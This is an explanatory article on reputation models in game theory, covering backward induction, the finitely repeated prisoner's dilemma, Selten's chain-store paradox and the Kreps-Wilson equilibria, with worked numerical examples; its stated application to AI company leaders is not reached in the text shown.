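# Reputation models in which a few principled players sustain cooperation until near the end, and what they predict for AI company leaders

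## Why should cooperation collapse when everyone knows the last round?

Reputation models are part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They describe people or groups, such as rival firms or a government and its voters, who deal with one another repeatedly without being sure of one another's motives. Economists built the best-known of these models around 1982 to explain why self-interested people cooperate even when they all know when their dealings will end, a question that had bothered game theorists since the 1950s. The same question arises for politicians in a final term. It might also arise for the head of an AI company who nears a decisive moment, when control of advanced AI could give its holder power that others can no longer take back. Applying the models to that case is an inference, because the economists who built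 them wrote mostly about competing firms. The original puzzle is clearest in a game called the prisoner's dilemma.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Police arrest two accomplices and hold them in separate cells. A prosecutor makes each of them the same offer. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge. Each prisoner is better off confessing whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither confesses than if both do.

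The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story. The game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that worked on military strategy. In early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row.

The two accomplices cooperate with each other by staying silent and defect by confessing. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) sets the payoffs so that only two numbers, *a* and *b*, can vary. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first and Column's second.

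| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | *b*, *a* |
| **Row defects** | *a*, *b* | 0, 0 |

The lone defector's payoff *a* is above 1 and the lone cooperator's payoff *b* is below 0. A further condition, that *a* + *b* is less than 2, ensures that players earn less by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating throughout. Suppose *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1. If Column cooperates, Row earns 1.5 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row earns 0 by defecting and loses 1 by cooperating. Row does better by defecting in both cases, so a self-interested player who plays once will defect.

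### Reasoning back from the last round

Now suppose the same pair plays three times. Each player learns the other's move after every round and wants the largest total payoff over all three. Game theorists call the game played in each round the "stage game."

Repeating the game three times does not sustain cooperation, although it might seem that the threat of punishment in round 2 would deter defection in round 1. Nothing comes after round 3, so it is the same as playing the stage game once, and both players defect. In round 2 both players can foresee this, so they know that their choices won't affect what happens in round 3. Only the round 2 payoff matters, and defecting gives a higher one. In round 1 both players can foresee defection in rounds 2 and 3, so they defect then too. They earn 0 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

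The argument extends to any number of rounds. Suppose that once *n* − 1 rounds remain, both players will defect to the end, whatever has happened before. With *n* rounds remaining, a player's move then affects only the current payoff, because the rest of the game is worth 0 either way. Defecting adds half a point or a full point, so both defect with *n* rounds remaining too. Since both defect when one round remains, they also defect when two remain, then three, and so on. Solving a game from its last round to its first is called backward induction. Sugden (1992), in *Inductive Reasoning in Repeated Games*, credits this use of it to a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa and reports that it has been widely accepted as valid ever since.

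Lengthening the game only increases the loss. Over a hundred rounds each player forgoes 100 points, although defecting against a cooperator earns only an extra half point each time. More complex plans don't help either. A plan may depend on everything that has happened so far, and Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, cites a count of more than two billion possible plans per player for a game of only five rounds. But if a pair of plans leads either player to cooperate in any round, at least one player could gain by changing plans. Constant defection is therefore the only outcome of any Nash equilibrium, which is a set of plans from which no player gains by departing alone.

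Defecting is the best response to any move in the single game, but constant defection is not the best response to every strategy in the repeated game. Suppose Column opens with cooperation and then copies Row's previous move. Over three rounds, Row earns 1.5 + 0 + 0 = 1.5 by always defecting, and 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.5 by cooperating twice and then defecting. Constant defection is therefore the right plan only if Row is sure that Column will not play this way.

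Backward induction needs a last round to start from. Without one, it is an equilibrium for two patient players to each cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. But almost any other pattern of play is also an equilibrium, including permanent defection, a result game theorists call the folk theorem. Rasmusen explains that this still holds if the game has a constant chance of ending after each round, but backward induction applies again if the game must end before some fixed date, even if players don't know exactly when.

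### Selten's chain store

Reinhard Selten, a German economist, found the same collapse in a story about shops. He circulated it as a working paper, Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, and published it in a journal in 1978. A chain has one branch in each of 20 towns. In each town one local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The rivals decide one after another, and each has seen everything that happened in the earlier towns. If a rival enters, the chain either accepts the newcomer peacefully or starts a price war. The payoffs in each town, as Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, sets them out, are these:

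| What happens in the town | Rival earns | Chain earns |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Rival enters, chain accepts | 2 | 2 |
| Rival enters, chain fights | 0 | 0 |

Most people think the chain should fight the first few entrants to frighten off the rest. Industrial economists had long reasoned this way. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) quotes one of them, F. M. Scherer, on how sharp price cuts in one market can deter rivals in others. The arithmetic also seems to support fighting. In an example from *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986), the chain earns nothing while fighting seven entrants, but the next nine rivals then stay out. The chain has now earned 45 with four towns still to come, whereas accepting all 20 rivals would earn it 40.

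The plan fails by backward induction. In town 20 there is no later rival to deter, so a chain that faces an entrant earns 2 by accepting and 0 by fighting, and it accepts. The rival can work this out, so it enters. In town 19 the chain would lose 2 points by fighting a price war and gain nothing in town 20, where the rival will enter anyway. The chain therefore accepts, and rival 19 enters too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 rivals enter and the chain never fights.

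This collapse rests on a slightly stronger assumption than the one in the prisoner's dilemma. Selten's analysis requires every planned move to still be the best one available when the time comes to make it. Without that requirement, there is also a Nash equilibrium in which the chain plans to fight every entrant and rivals stay out because they expect a price war. The chain loses nothing by making this threat as long as nobody enters. The requirement excludes such equilibria because a chain that faced an entrant in the last town would not carry out the threat, so the rival should ignore it.

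Selten accepted the proof but did not believe its conclusion. Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023), in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*, reproduce the passage in which he admitted that he would fight early entrants himself in the chain's position, and that most people seemed to share the inclination. He had found that mathematically trained people granted the logic of the induction, "but they refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior". He called the result a paradox for that reason, since the theory itself contains no contradiction. His own remedy was a theory of limited rationality in which calculation is only one of several levels at which people reach decisions, so someone can follow the proof and still act against it.

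### What people do instead

Experiments support his doubts. Kreps and colleagues describe a common pattern in a very large number of prisoner's dilemma experiments, in which both players cooperate for at least some time and earn more than backward induction predicts. Cooperation typically lasts for many rounds and breaks down close to the end. Early results were less uniform. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, tried to explain why some experimenters had found little cooperation, and attributed the disagreement largely to differences in technique.

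Both the long cooperation and its late failure need explaining. John Nash, commenting on Flood and Dresher's hundred-round experiment, thought that people cannot reason back through a hundred moves. This could explain both facts, since players who can look only two or three moves ahead would cooperate until the end was near. But it does not explain why Selten's colleagues, who could follow the induction perfectly well, refused to act on it. In Raiffa's informal experiments, too, neither tutored nor untutored players behaved as the induction predicts. Something other than a failure to calculate seems to be at work, and the players' beliefs about each other are a likely place to look.

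### Common knowledge, types and priors

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Backward induction assumes common knowledge that both players are self-interested and have the payoffs in the table. In the last round, Row needs to know only Row's own payoffs. With two rounds left, Row must also know that Column is self-interested, because otherwise cooperating now might earn cooperation in the last round. With three left, Row must also know that Column knows that Row is self-interested. Each extra round adds a layer of knowledge, so a hundred-round game needs ninety-nine layers.

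Few people are that sure others will act in their own interest. Rosenthal used to put a problem to people he met. Player 1 may either take *x* dollars and end the game, or let player 2 decide whether both get nothing or player 2 gets one dollar and player 1 gets a million. A self-interested player 2 takes the dollar, so player 1 should turn down any *x* below a million. Even when Rosenthal described player 2 as very sensible, people invariably said they would take less than a million. He concluded that when the stakes are high, people do not wholly depend on others to act in their own interest.

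Philosophers have also questioned why, if Column cooperates in the first round of the three-round game, Row should still trust the theory to predict Column's next move, since the theory ruled out the first one. *Backward-Induction Arguments* (2022) defends the induction for ideally rational and well-informed players, arguing that the assumptions about their rationality should also cover what would be true after a surprise. It grants that little follows for ordinary, imperfect players. That concession matters here because firms and politicians are ordinary players.

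Game theorists model this kind of doubt with a method from the economist John Harsanyi. Before the first round, a random draw determines a player's type, meaning the player's motives or rule of conduct. The player learns the result, while the others know only the odds. Kreps and Wilson apply this to the chain store by having rivals assign a small probability to the chain gaining from price wars. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two types are a committed type, who follows a fixed rule of conduct whatever the short-run gain from breaking it, and a strategic type, who behaves well only when doing so benefits them over the remaining rounds. The prior is the probability that others assign, at the start, to a player being the committed type. The prior is common knowledge, so the players still share a good deal of certainty, but about the odds rather than about each other's types.

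As play goes on, the others update the prior using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose the prior probability that a player is committed is 10%, and that in a certain round committed types always cooperate while strategic types cooperate half the time. Out of 100 such players, all 10 committed ones cooperate, and so do 45 of the 90 strategic ones. Since 10 of the 55 who cooperate are committed, an observer who sees a player cooperate raises the probability from 10% to 10/55, or about 18%. If *p* is the old probability and *q* is the chance that a strategic type cooperates, the new probability is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). If strategic types were certain to cooperate (*q* = 1), the observer would learn nothing and the probability would stay at 10%. If the player defects, it falls to zero, because a committed type never defects.

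In these models, a player's reputation is the probability the other player currently assigns to their being the committed type. Even a small prior probability leaves a gap in the proof that cooperation collapses. Suppose the committed type returns cooperation for cooperation. In the round before last, Row can no longer be sure that Column's final move is fixed in advance, since it may depend on what Row does now. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson built their 1982 solution on that gap.

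## How can a small chance of a principled player keep others cooperating?

Kreps and colleagues changed one assumption in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their first model, Column starts with a belief that there is some probability δ (delta), possibly very small, that Row is a committed type who can only play tit-for-tat. This type cooperates in the first round and then copies Column's previous move. Otherwise Row is strategic. Both players know that Column is strategic.

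A small chance δ that a player is principled is enough to restore cooperation in a long game, with both players cooperating in all but a limited number of rounds. The limit depends on δ and the payoffs, but not on the length of the game.

Tit-for-tat was a natural choice for the committed type. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs for a 200-round prisoner's dilemma, and each of the 14 entries played every other. Rasmusen (2005) recounts in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* that Anatol Rapoport won with tit-for-tat, then won again with it in a second, larger tournament. The strategy never defects first, retaliates at once, and forgives an opponent who goes back to cooperating. It never outscores its opponent in a match, but it won the tournaments by accumulating points from cooperation.

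If most people followed tit-for-tat, the puzzle would largely disappear, because a strategic player would cooperate with them until near the end. Rasmusen notes that a model that assumed this would beg the question. Surprisingly, a δ of a few per cent or less also sustains cooperation.

The result concerns sequential equilibria, in which every planned move is the best one available from that point on, given what the player then believes, and players revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The rule does not apply after an event that had zero probability in the equilibrium, because the formula would divide by zero. The most important such event here is Row defecting straight after Column has cooperated. Column can then be sure that Row is not the committed type, because that type cannot make that move.

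### What exposure costs Row

Step 1 of the eight-step proof is backward induction. If it ever becomes common knowledge that Row is strategic, the rest of the game is an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, so both players defect in every remaining round and earn 0 from then on. A strategic Row can cause this with a single move, because the committed type always copies Column's previous move. If Row defects right after Column cooperates, or cooperates right after Column defects, it becomes common knowledge that Row is strategic.

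Step 2 is that a strategic Row always answers a defection with a defection. Defecting earns Row more in the current round, whatever Column does. Cooperating would also reveal that Row is strategic, leaving Row with 0 for the rest of the game, whereas a Row that defects can guarantee at least 0 by defecting in every remaining round. Both types of Row therefore retaliate in the round after Column defects, so Column learns nothing about Row from the retaliation.

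### Why Column takes the gamble

Column has to decide whether to cooperate with someone who is probably only pretending to be principled. Let *n* be the number of rounds left and *p* be Row's current reputation. Suppose Column cooperated in the previous round. One simple plan for Column, considered in Step 3, is to keep cooperating until Row defects and then defect in every remaining round.

A committed Row never defects first, so against that type the plan earns 1 point in each of the *n* rounds. At worst, a strategic Row defects at once, and Column earns *b* (a negative number) and then at least 0. The expected payoff is therefore at least *pn* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which is more than *pn* + *b*. In equilibrium, Column does at least as well as it would with this plan.

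Suppose a lone defector still earns 1.5 points but a lone cooperator now loses only half a point, so *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −0.5. With 200 rounds left and a reputation of 5%, the plan at worst gives Column a 5% chance of earning 200 points and a 95% chance of losing half a point, so it is worth at least 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 points. Defecting in every round instead would earn Column at most 1.5 points in total, since either type of Row would retaliate from the next round on.

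Rasmusen reaches the same answer with worse odds. His game lasts 10,001 rounds and gives each player 5 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting alone and −5 for cooperating alone. There is a 1% chance that Row will cooperate until Column defects and then defect in every later round. He first assumes that Row otherwise defects in every round. If Column defects only in the last round or after Row has defected, its expected payoff is 495.15. If Column always defects, it is 0.1. Column should therefore try cooperating, even though there is a 99% chance that Row will exploit it immediately.

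Step 4 considers how Column can restore cooperation after defecting. Row will retaliate in the next round whichever type it is, so Column must cooperate in that round and earn *b*. Row's reputation is still *p* afterwards, and *n* − 1 rounds remain. From there Column can expect at least *p*(*n* − 1) + *b*, for a total of at least *p*(*n* − 1) + 2*b*. In the 200-round example this total is at least 8.95 points, so Column can recover from an early defection with little loss.

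### Why a strategic Row copies tit-for-tat

If Column is willing to cooperate for thousands of rounds, the aggressive Row in Rasmusen's example would do far better to cooperate too and defect only near the end. Steps 5 and 6 turn this observation into a proof.

Step 5 is a lower bound on what a strategic Row can earn by copying tit-for-tat. When Column defects against a cooperating Row, Column earns *a* and Row earns *b*. Row then defects until Column cooperates again, and in that round Row earns *a* and Column earns *b*. At worst, the game ends before Column cooperates again, which leaves Row *a* − *b* behind. Column does no worse against a Row who copies tit-for-tat than against one who follows the equilibrium plan, so Column still earns at least *p*(*n* − 1) + 2*b*. Subtracting *a* − *b* gives Row at least *p*(*n* − 1) + 3*b* − *a*.

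Step 6 compares Row's two moves in a round where Column has just cooperated. Defecting earns at most *a* now and nothing later, because it exposes Row. Cooperating earns at least *b* now, and at least *p*(*n* − 2) + 3*b* − *a* over the rounds that follow. Row will certainly cooperate if

*b* + *p*(*n* − 2) + 3*b* − *a* > *a*,

which rearranges to

*n* > (2*a* − 4*b* + 2*p*) / *p*.

With the same payoffs and a reputation of 5%, this gives *n* > 102. With 200 rounds left, for example, cooperating is worth at least 6.4 points to Row, and defecting is worth at most 1.5.

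While more than 102 rounds remain, then, a strategic Row plays tit-for-tat with certainty. Both types act alike in this pooling phase, so by Bayes' rule Column doesn't revise the prior. In a game of 1,000 rounds, Column will still put the chance that Row is principled at 5% after Row has cooperated almost 900 times.

In the pooling phase, Row's good conduct preserves its reputation but does not improve it. Column keeps cooperating because even a strategic Row has too much to lose by defecting. As Rasmusen puts it, Column does not care whether Row is pretending, so long as the pretence lasts.

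### A ceiling that does not depend on the length of the game

Row never defects first during the pooling phase, but Column might. Because Row copies Column's moves in those rounds, an early defection lowers Column's earnings before the end phase, when a strategic Row may begin to defect. Column would accept that loss only for better treatment in the end phase, which is too short to make up for a large loss. Step 7 uses this to bound the number of early defections.

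With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −0.5, Column loses one point for each early defection. Defecting once and then cooperating again earns 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 over two rounds instead of 2, and each further round of defection loses another point. Column could instead cooperate until Row defects. This plan earns a point in every round until 102 remain, and loses at most half a point after that. If Column were losing much more than a hundred points in total from early defections, it would switch to this plan.

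The general formula in Kreps and colleagues is slightly more generous. Column defects early fewer than

(2*a* − 5*b* + 2δ) / (δ × *m*)

times, where *m* is the smaller of 2 − *a* − *b* and 1. At a prior of 5% this is 112. Row answers each defection with at most one more, so fewer than 224 rounds before the last 102 can contain a defection. The ceiling for the whole game is therefore 326 rounds.

That ceiling holds in every sequential equilibrium. Step 8 gets a lower one by leaving some equilibria out. Early defections waste points for both players. If they remove such a defection and carry on as though it had never happened, the result is another equilibrium that both prefer. Step 8 therefore considers only equilibria that are not Pareto-dominated, meaning that no other sequential equilibrium makes one player better off without making the other worse off. In these equilibria nobody defects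 while more than

1 + (2*a* − 4*b* + 2δ) / δ

rounds remain. With δ = 0.05 this is 1 + 5.1/0.05 = 103 rounds, and with δ = 0.01 it is 1 + 5.02/0.01 = 503.

| Prior (δ) | No other equilibrium is better for the players: defection only in the last | Every sequential equilibrium: rounds with defection, anywhere in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53 rounds | fewer than 166 |
| 5% | 103 rounds | fewer than 326 |
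| 1% | 503 rounds | fewer than 1,606 |

The larger ceiling assumes only that both players reason as sequential equilibrium requires, while the smaller one also assumes that they avoid getting stuck in a pattern both would like to leave. Two people who can talk beforehand could plausibly avoid this, but rationality alone doesn't ensure it. Kreps and colleagues' second model, in which the doubt concerns the other player's payoffs in each round, guarantees even less, because some of its equilibria contain no lasting cooperation.

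Neither formula depends on the length of the game. At a prior of 5%, players in the better equilibria cooperate in all but at most 103 rounds, whether the game has 1,000 rounds or 10,000. Rasmusen gives an example in which defection can occur in at most 2,500 rounds. Players might defect throughout a game of 2,500 rounds, but in a game of 10,000 they must cooperate in at least 7,500.

With a ceiling of 103 rounds, the theorem doesn't guarantee any cooperation in a game of 100, the length that Flood and Dresher chose for their experiment. The ceiling equals 3 + (2*a* − 4*b*)/δ, so dividing the prior δ by five makes it about five times as high. However small δ is, a long enough game will contain cooperation, but at a prior of one in a thousand the game has to be longer than 5,000 rounds before the theorem guarantees any.

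### How loose the ceiling is

Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their ceilings are too high. In their example, *a* = 1.5, *b* = −1 and δ = 1, which means Column is certain of facing tit-for-tat. Column should then defect only in the last round, when Row can no longer retaliate. The formula gives 10 rounds, but the correct answer is one.

Much of the slack comes from step 6, which compares the best possible result of defecting with the worst possible result of cooperating. In the example with *b* = −0.5, defecting earns Row at most 1.5 points, while the worst-case losses counted against cooperating add up to 3.5. At a prior of 5%, each of these points takes 20 more rounds of cooperation to outweigh. The worst-case losses alone therefore account for 70 of the 102 rounds, though in practice Row would be unlikely to suffer them all.

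The end phase could be shorter under a different version of the argument. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) let each player be, with small probability, a committed type who cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for ever. With *n* rounds left, a strategic player who cooperates earns at least *n* points if the other player is committed, and loses at most half a point otherwise. If each player has a 5% chance of being committed and the payoffs are again 1.5 and −0.5, cooperating is worth at least 0.05*n* − 0.475 and defecting at most 1.5. Both players therefore cooperate whenever 40 or more rounds remain, compared with 104 or more under the tit-for-tat formula.

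Fudenberg and Maskin's result is weaker than that of Kreps and colleagues, who show that defection is limited in every sequential equilibrium of their game. Fudenberg and Maskin show only that a cooperative equilibrium exists, and they choose the players' beliefs after an unexpected move to support it.

Robert Wilson, one of the four, also built an unpublished model of a firm defending its market against newcomers. According to Rasmusen, the firm holds out until seven rounds from the end, although the probability of the unusual type is only 0.8%. With the payoffs used here, the tit-for-tat formula gives 628 rounds at that probability. The comparison is rough because the games differ, but it supports the view that the general ceiling greatly overstates the length of the end phase. Kreps and colleagues did not work out exact play in the last rounds, which they found very complex.

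### Does somebody have to be irrational?

Adding a player who cannot choose may seem to defeat the aim of explaining cooperation between rational players. Kreps and colleagues mention an alternative in which Row can choose freely, but with probability δ has preferences that make tit-for-tat the best thing to do in any circumstances. They say that the same results hold, with a slightly longer proof. On this reading, the committed type is a person who cares about reciprocity for its own sake, and δ is the probability that others assign to Row being such a person.

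Outsiders can have other reasons for doubt, and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), a companion article about firms that start price wars, lists several. The firm might be playing a larger game that outsiders see only part of, or it might have committed itself in advance to an aggressive policy. It also consists of many people with their own preferences and information, so there is no compelling reason to expect its decisions to maximise any single goal. Each of these gives rivals a reason to treat past conduct as a guide to future conduct, which is all the proof requires.

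The preference for tit-for-tat is still unusual because it is about a pattern of play across rounds, whereas players in an ordinary repeated game simply add up their payoffs from each round. Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, show that even this departure is unnecessary. For any committed type, they construct a "twin" who can play any strategy and wants the largest sum of round-by-round payoffs, but is unsure what those payoffs are and holds unusual beliefs about them. For the tit-for-tat type, the twin's beliefs make tit-for-tat the only plan that makes sense, and an ordinary strategic player facing the twin is in the same position as one facing the committed type.

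Weinstein and Yildiz's construction logically answers the charge of irrationality, but it describes few real people. The twin's beliefs are complicated, especially in long games, and they acknowledge that the method depends on players who do not know their own payoffs. They also prove that if everyone knows the payoffs lie very close to those of the standard prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in every round, however long the game. Even a high probability of a slightly different opponent therefore cannot sustain cooperation, though a small probability of a very different one can.

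### When both players already know that Row is strategic

In the model so far, Column is unsure what type of player Row is. Kreps and colleagues argue that cooperation can survive even without this doubt. They sketch a variant with three possible states of the world, which Row and Column cannot always tell apart.

| State | Row's type | What Row knows | What Column knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Committed to tit-for-tat | It is state 1 | It is state 1 or 2 |
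| 2 | Strategic | It is state 2 or 3 | It is state 1 or 2 |
| 3 | Strategic | It is state 2 or 3 | It is state 3 |

Suppose that state 3 is true and was very likely from the start. Row is strategic, and Column knows it. But Row cannot tell state 3 from state 2, in which Column would still be unsure, so Row does not know that Column knows. Row therefore copies tit-for-tat until near the end, hoping Column will believe Row might be principled. Column is not deceived but cooperates anyway, because cooperating earns a point a round and revealing what it knows would end the cooperation.

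In a fourth state, Row is strategic, Column knows this, and Row knows that Column knows, but Column is not sure that Row knows. Row keeps up the pretence despite knowing that it has failed, and Column acts deceived in the hope that Row has not noticed. Kreps and colleagues say that more such states could be added indefinitely, and that cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as it is not common knowledge that Row is strategic. They state these results without giving proofs.

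Milgrom and Roberts work through a small example of the same kind in numbers. A chain faces two rivals, one after the other. In each market the chain earns 1 if the rival stays out, 0 if it accepts the rival and −0.2 if it fights. A rival earns 0.8 by staying out, 1 by entering peacefully and 0 if it meets a price war. There are three equally likely states:

- The chain is a predator that always fights.
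- The chain is not a predator, but the second rival cannot tell.
- The chain is not a predator, and the second rival knows it.

The first rival always knows which state is true. The chain knows whether it is a predator, but a chain that is not a predator cannot tell how much the second rival knows.

Suppose the third state is true and the first rival enters. If the chain accepts, the second rival will enter too, and the chain earns 0. If it fights, it loses 0.2, but it sees an even chance that the second rival is uninformed. An uninformed rival that sees a price war thinks the chain is equally likely to be a predator or a bluffer, so it expects 0.5 from entering and prefers the 0.8 from staying out. Fighting is therefore worth −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 to the chain, more than the 0 from accepting, so the chain will fight. The first rival can work this out, so it stays out.

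All three firms know that the chain is not a predator, and this is common knowledge between the chain and the first rival. The threat still works because the chain does not know what the second rival knows. Doubt about what a third firm knows can therefore sustain a reputation that the two firms dealing with each other both know is false.

This shows how fragile backward induction is. Milgrom and Roberts point out that under full common knowledge, a rival would expect the chain to accept the next entrant even after watching it fight every previous one, because no evidence can change a belief held with certainty. Past conduct becomes informative again with a little uncertainty, even if it is only about what players believe about each other's beliefs. The uncertainty need not concern motives. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* contains a proof that a very small departure from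 common knowledge of the number of rounds also makes cooperation possible.

In these models, cooperation can therefore continue after Column privately finds out that Row is strategic, even if Row suspects that Column knows. But if Row defects right after Column has cooperated, both see it, and each knows that the other has seen it. Neither can then keep pretending that Row might be principled, so cooperation ends in the next round.

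## What happens, round by round, as the end approaches?

Kreps and colleagues could put an upper limit on the length of the end phase but could not work out what happens during it. Kreps and Wilson solved a simpler game, Selten's chain store, in which each rival makes one decision and cares only about its own town. Their solution gives the probability of every move in every town.

They choose units that keep the algebra simple. A rival earns 0 by staying out, *b* by entering peacefully and *b* − 1 by entering and facing a price war, where *b* is between 0 and 1. The chain earns *a* if the rival stays out, 0 if it accepts the rival and −1 if it fights, where *a* is greater than 1. (Both letters meant something else in the prisoner's dilemma.) A rival that expects a price war with probability *w* gains *b* − *w* on average from entering, so it enters only if *w* is below *b*. Selten's payoffs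 correspond to *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5.

Rivals initially believe with probability δ that the chain is a committed type, which gains from price wars and always fights. Otherwise, the chain is strategic and has the payoffs above.

### Working back from the last town

In the last town, only a committed chain fights an entrant, so the chance of a price war equals the chain's reputation *p*. The last rival therefore enters if *p* is below *b*.

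With two towns left, suppose again that *p* is below *b* and that a rival has entered. If rivals expect a strategic chain to fight for certain, they learn nothing from a price war. The chain's reputation stays below *b*, the last rival enters anyway, and the chain gains nothing from the war. If rivals expect a strategic chain to accept for certain, a price war proves that the chain is committed. The last rival then stays out, and the chain gains *a* from a war that cost it 1. Either expectation would give a strategic chain a reason to do the opposite.

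In equilibrium, the strategic chain sometimes fights, with the probability that makes a price war raise its reputation to exactly *b*. At that reputation the last rival is indifferent between entering and staying out, and it stays out with probability 1/*a*. The chain's average gain from the war is then *a* × 1/*a* = 1, which equals the war's cost, so the chain is indifferent between fighting and accepting entry.

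By Bayes' rule, the reputation after a price war is *p*/*w*, where *w* is the overall chance of a war. Raising it to *b* requires *w* = *p*/*b*. The rival with two towns left enters if *w* is below *b*, which means that *p* is below *b*². Repeating the step gives a threshold for *p* of *b*³ with three towns left, and *b*ⁿ with *n* left.

- **Rivals.** With *n* towns left, a rival stays out if *p* is above *b*ⁿ and enters if *p* is below it. If the two are equal, it stays out with probability 1/*a*.
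- **The strategic chain.** It fights an entrant for certain if *p* is at least *b*ⁿ⁻¹. If *p* is lower, it fights with probability (1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹)*p* / ((1 − *p*)*b*ⁿ⁻¹). In the last town it accepts.
- **Reputation.** It stays the same if nobody enters. A price war raises it to *b*ⁿ⁻¹ if it was lower, and leaves it alone otherwise. Once the chain accepts an entrant, its reputation is zero for the rest of the game, even if it fights later.

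Other equilibria exist, but they require rivals to hold odd beliefs. In one of Kreps and Wilson's examples, with two towns, *b* equal to 0.5 and a prior of two thirds, both types of chain accept the first entrant because the last rival would take a price war as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson exclude such cases by requiring that fighting never lowers a reputation. Unless the prior equals one of the thresholds, every sequential equilibrium that meets this condition produces the play described above.

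### The last four towns

Kreps and Wilson trace an example with *b* = 0.5 and a prior of 10%. With Selten's 20 towns and his payoffs, it runs like this, provided the chain fights every entrant it meets:

| Town | Towns left, counting this one | Reputation | Reputation needed to keep the rival out | What the rival does | Chance that a strategic chain would fight | Overall chance of a price war after entry |
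|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 20–5 | 10% | 3.1% or less | stays out | 100% | 100% |
| 17 | 4 | 10% | 6.25% | stays out | 78% | 80% |
| 18 | 3 | 10% | 12.5% | enters | 33% | 40% |
| 19 | 2 | 25% | 25% | stays out two times in three | 33% | 50% |
| 20 | 1 | 50% | 50% | stays out two times in three | 0% | 50% |

In the first 16 towns even a strategic chain would be certain to fight, so nobody enters. In town 17 it would accept entry about one time in five, but a rival needs an even chance of being accepted, so that rival stays out too. Rival 18 is the first to enter. It faces a 40% chance of a price war, because 10% of chains are committed to fighting and a third of the other 90% would also fight.

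A strategic chain accepts rival 18's entry two times in three, and rivals 19 and 20 then enter as well. If it fights instead, its reputation jumps to 25%, which leaves rival 19 indifferent between entering and staying out. If rival 19 stays out, the chain has no chance to fight again, so its reputation stays at 25%. That is below the 50% needed to deter rival 20, which enters for certain. The last row of the table applies only if rival 19 enters and the chain fights again.

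On average, a strategic chain earns no more from the last three towns than it would by accepting every entrant there, but it faces no competitors in the first 17. In Selten's original units, it earns 17 × 5 = 85 points from those towns and an average of 6 from the last three, for a total of 91. It would earn 40 if everyone were sure that it was strategic.

### Why a clean record stops reassuring anyone

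No rival enters before town 18, so none has seen the chain accept an entrant, and its reputation is the same as at the start. But the reputation it needs to deter entry has doubled with each town that passed, from far below 10% to 12.5%. Rivals begin to doubt the chain because they can see how few towns remain and how little a strategic chain still has to protect.

Good conduct also becomes informative at this point. Rivals would learn nothing from a price war in town 5, because both types of chain would fight there. A war in town 18 raises the chain's reputation from 10% to 25%, because two thirds of strategic chains would have avoided it. Conduct is informative only in rounds where a strategic player is tempted to behave differently, which are also the rounds where the player is least reliable.

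This also limits how long the dangerous period can last. A rival enters only if it thinks the chance that the chain will fight is at most *b*. If the chain does fight, its reputation rises, by Bayes' rule, by a factor of at least 1/*b*, so it at least doubles when *b* is 0.5. A reputation that starts at 10% therefore passes 50% by the third fight, and above 50% no rival wants to enter even in the last town. Kreps and Wilson use this argument to show that if the starting reputation is above *b*ᵐ, at most *m* rivals have any chance of entering, however many towns there are.

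### How long does the end phase last?

The end phase begins when a strategic chain would no longer be certain to fight. The number of towns left at that point is the smallest *n* for which *b*ⁿ is below the prior δ, which is roughly log δ / log *b*, rounded up.

| Prior | End phase if *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 11 rounds |
| 1% | 3 rounds | 7 rounds | 21 rounds |
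| 0.1% | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 31 rounds |

At *b* = 0.5, making the prior ten times smaller adds only three or four rounds to the final stretch in which rivals might enter. The length of that stretch does not depend on the length of the game, so with a thousand towns and a prior of one in a thousand, rivals stay out of at least 990. For any prior above zero, the strategic chain's average payoff per town approaches *a*, the payoff from an undisturbed monopoly, as the number of towns grows. If the prior is exactly zero, the average payoff is 0.

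The lower ceiling for the tit-for-tat model, by contrast, grows about tenfold when the prior falls tenfold. At a prior of 1% it was 503 rounds, compared with seven in the chain-store model. The two models differ in their games and also in their methods, since the chain-store solution includes how much a player's reputation rises after passing a test near the end, which the tit-for-tat proof leaves out. Wilson's unpublished model, which has a seven-round end phase, agrees with the chain-store formula if *b* is one half.

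The outsiders' payoffs matter as much as the prior. If *b* is 0.8, a rival gains 0.8 from peaceful entry and loses only 0.2 in a war, so it stays away only if it is at least 80% sure of a war. At a prior of 1%, raising *b* to 0.8 triples the end phase, from 7 rounds to 21.

A short game may consist entirely of this final phase. At a prior of 0.1% and *b* = 0.5, a chain with nine or fewer towns faces an entrant in the first town.

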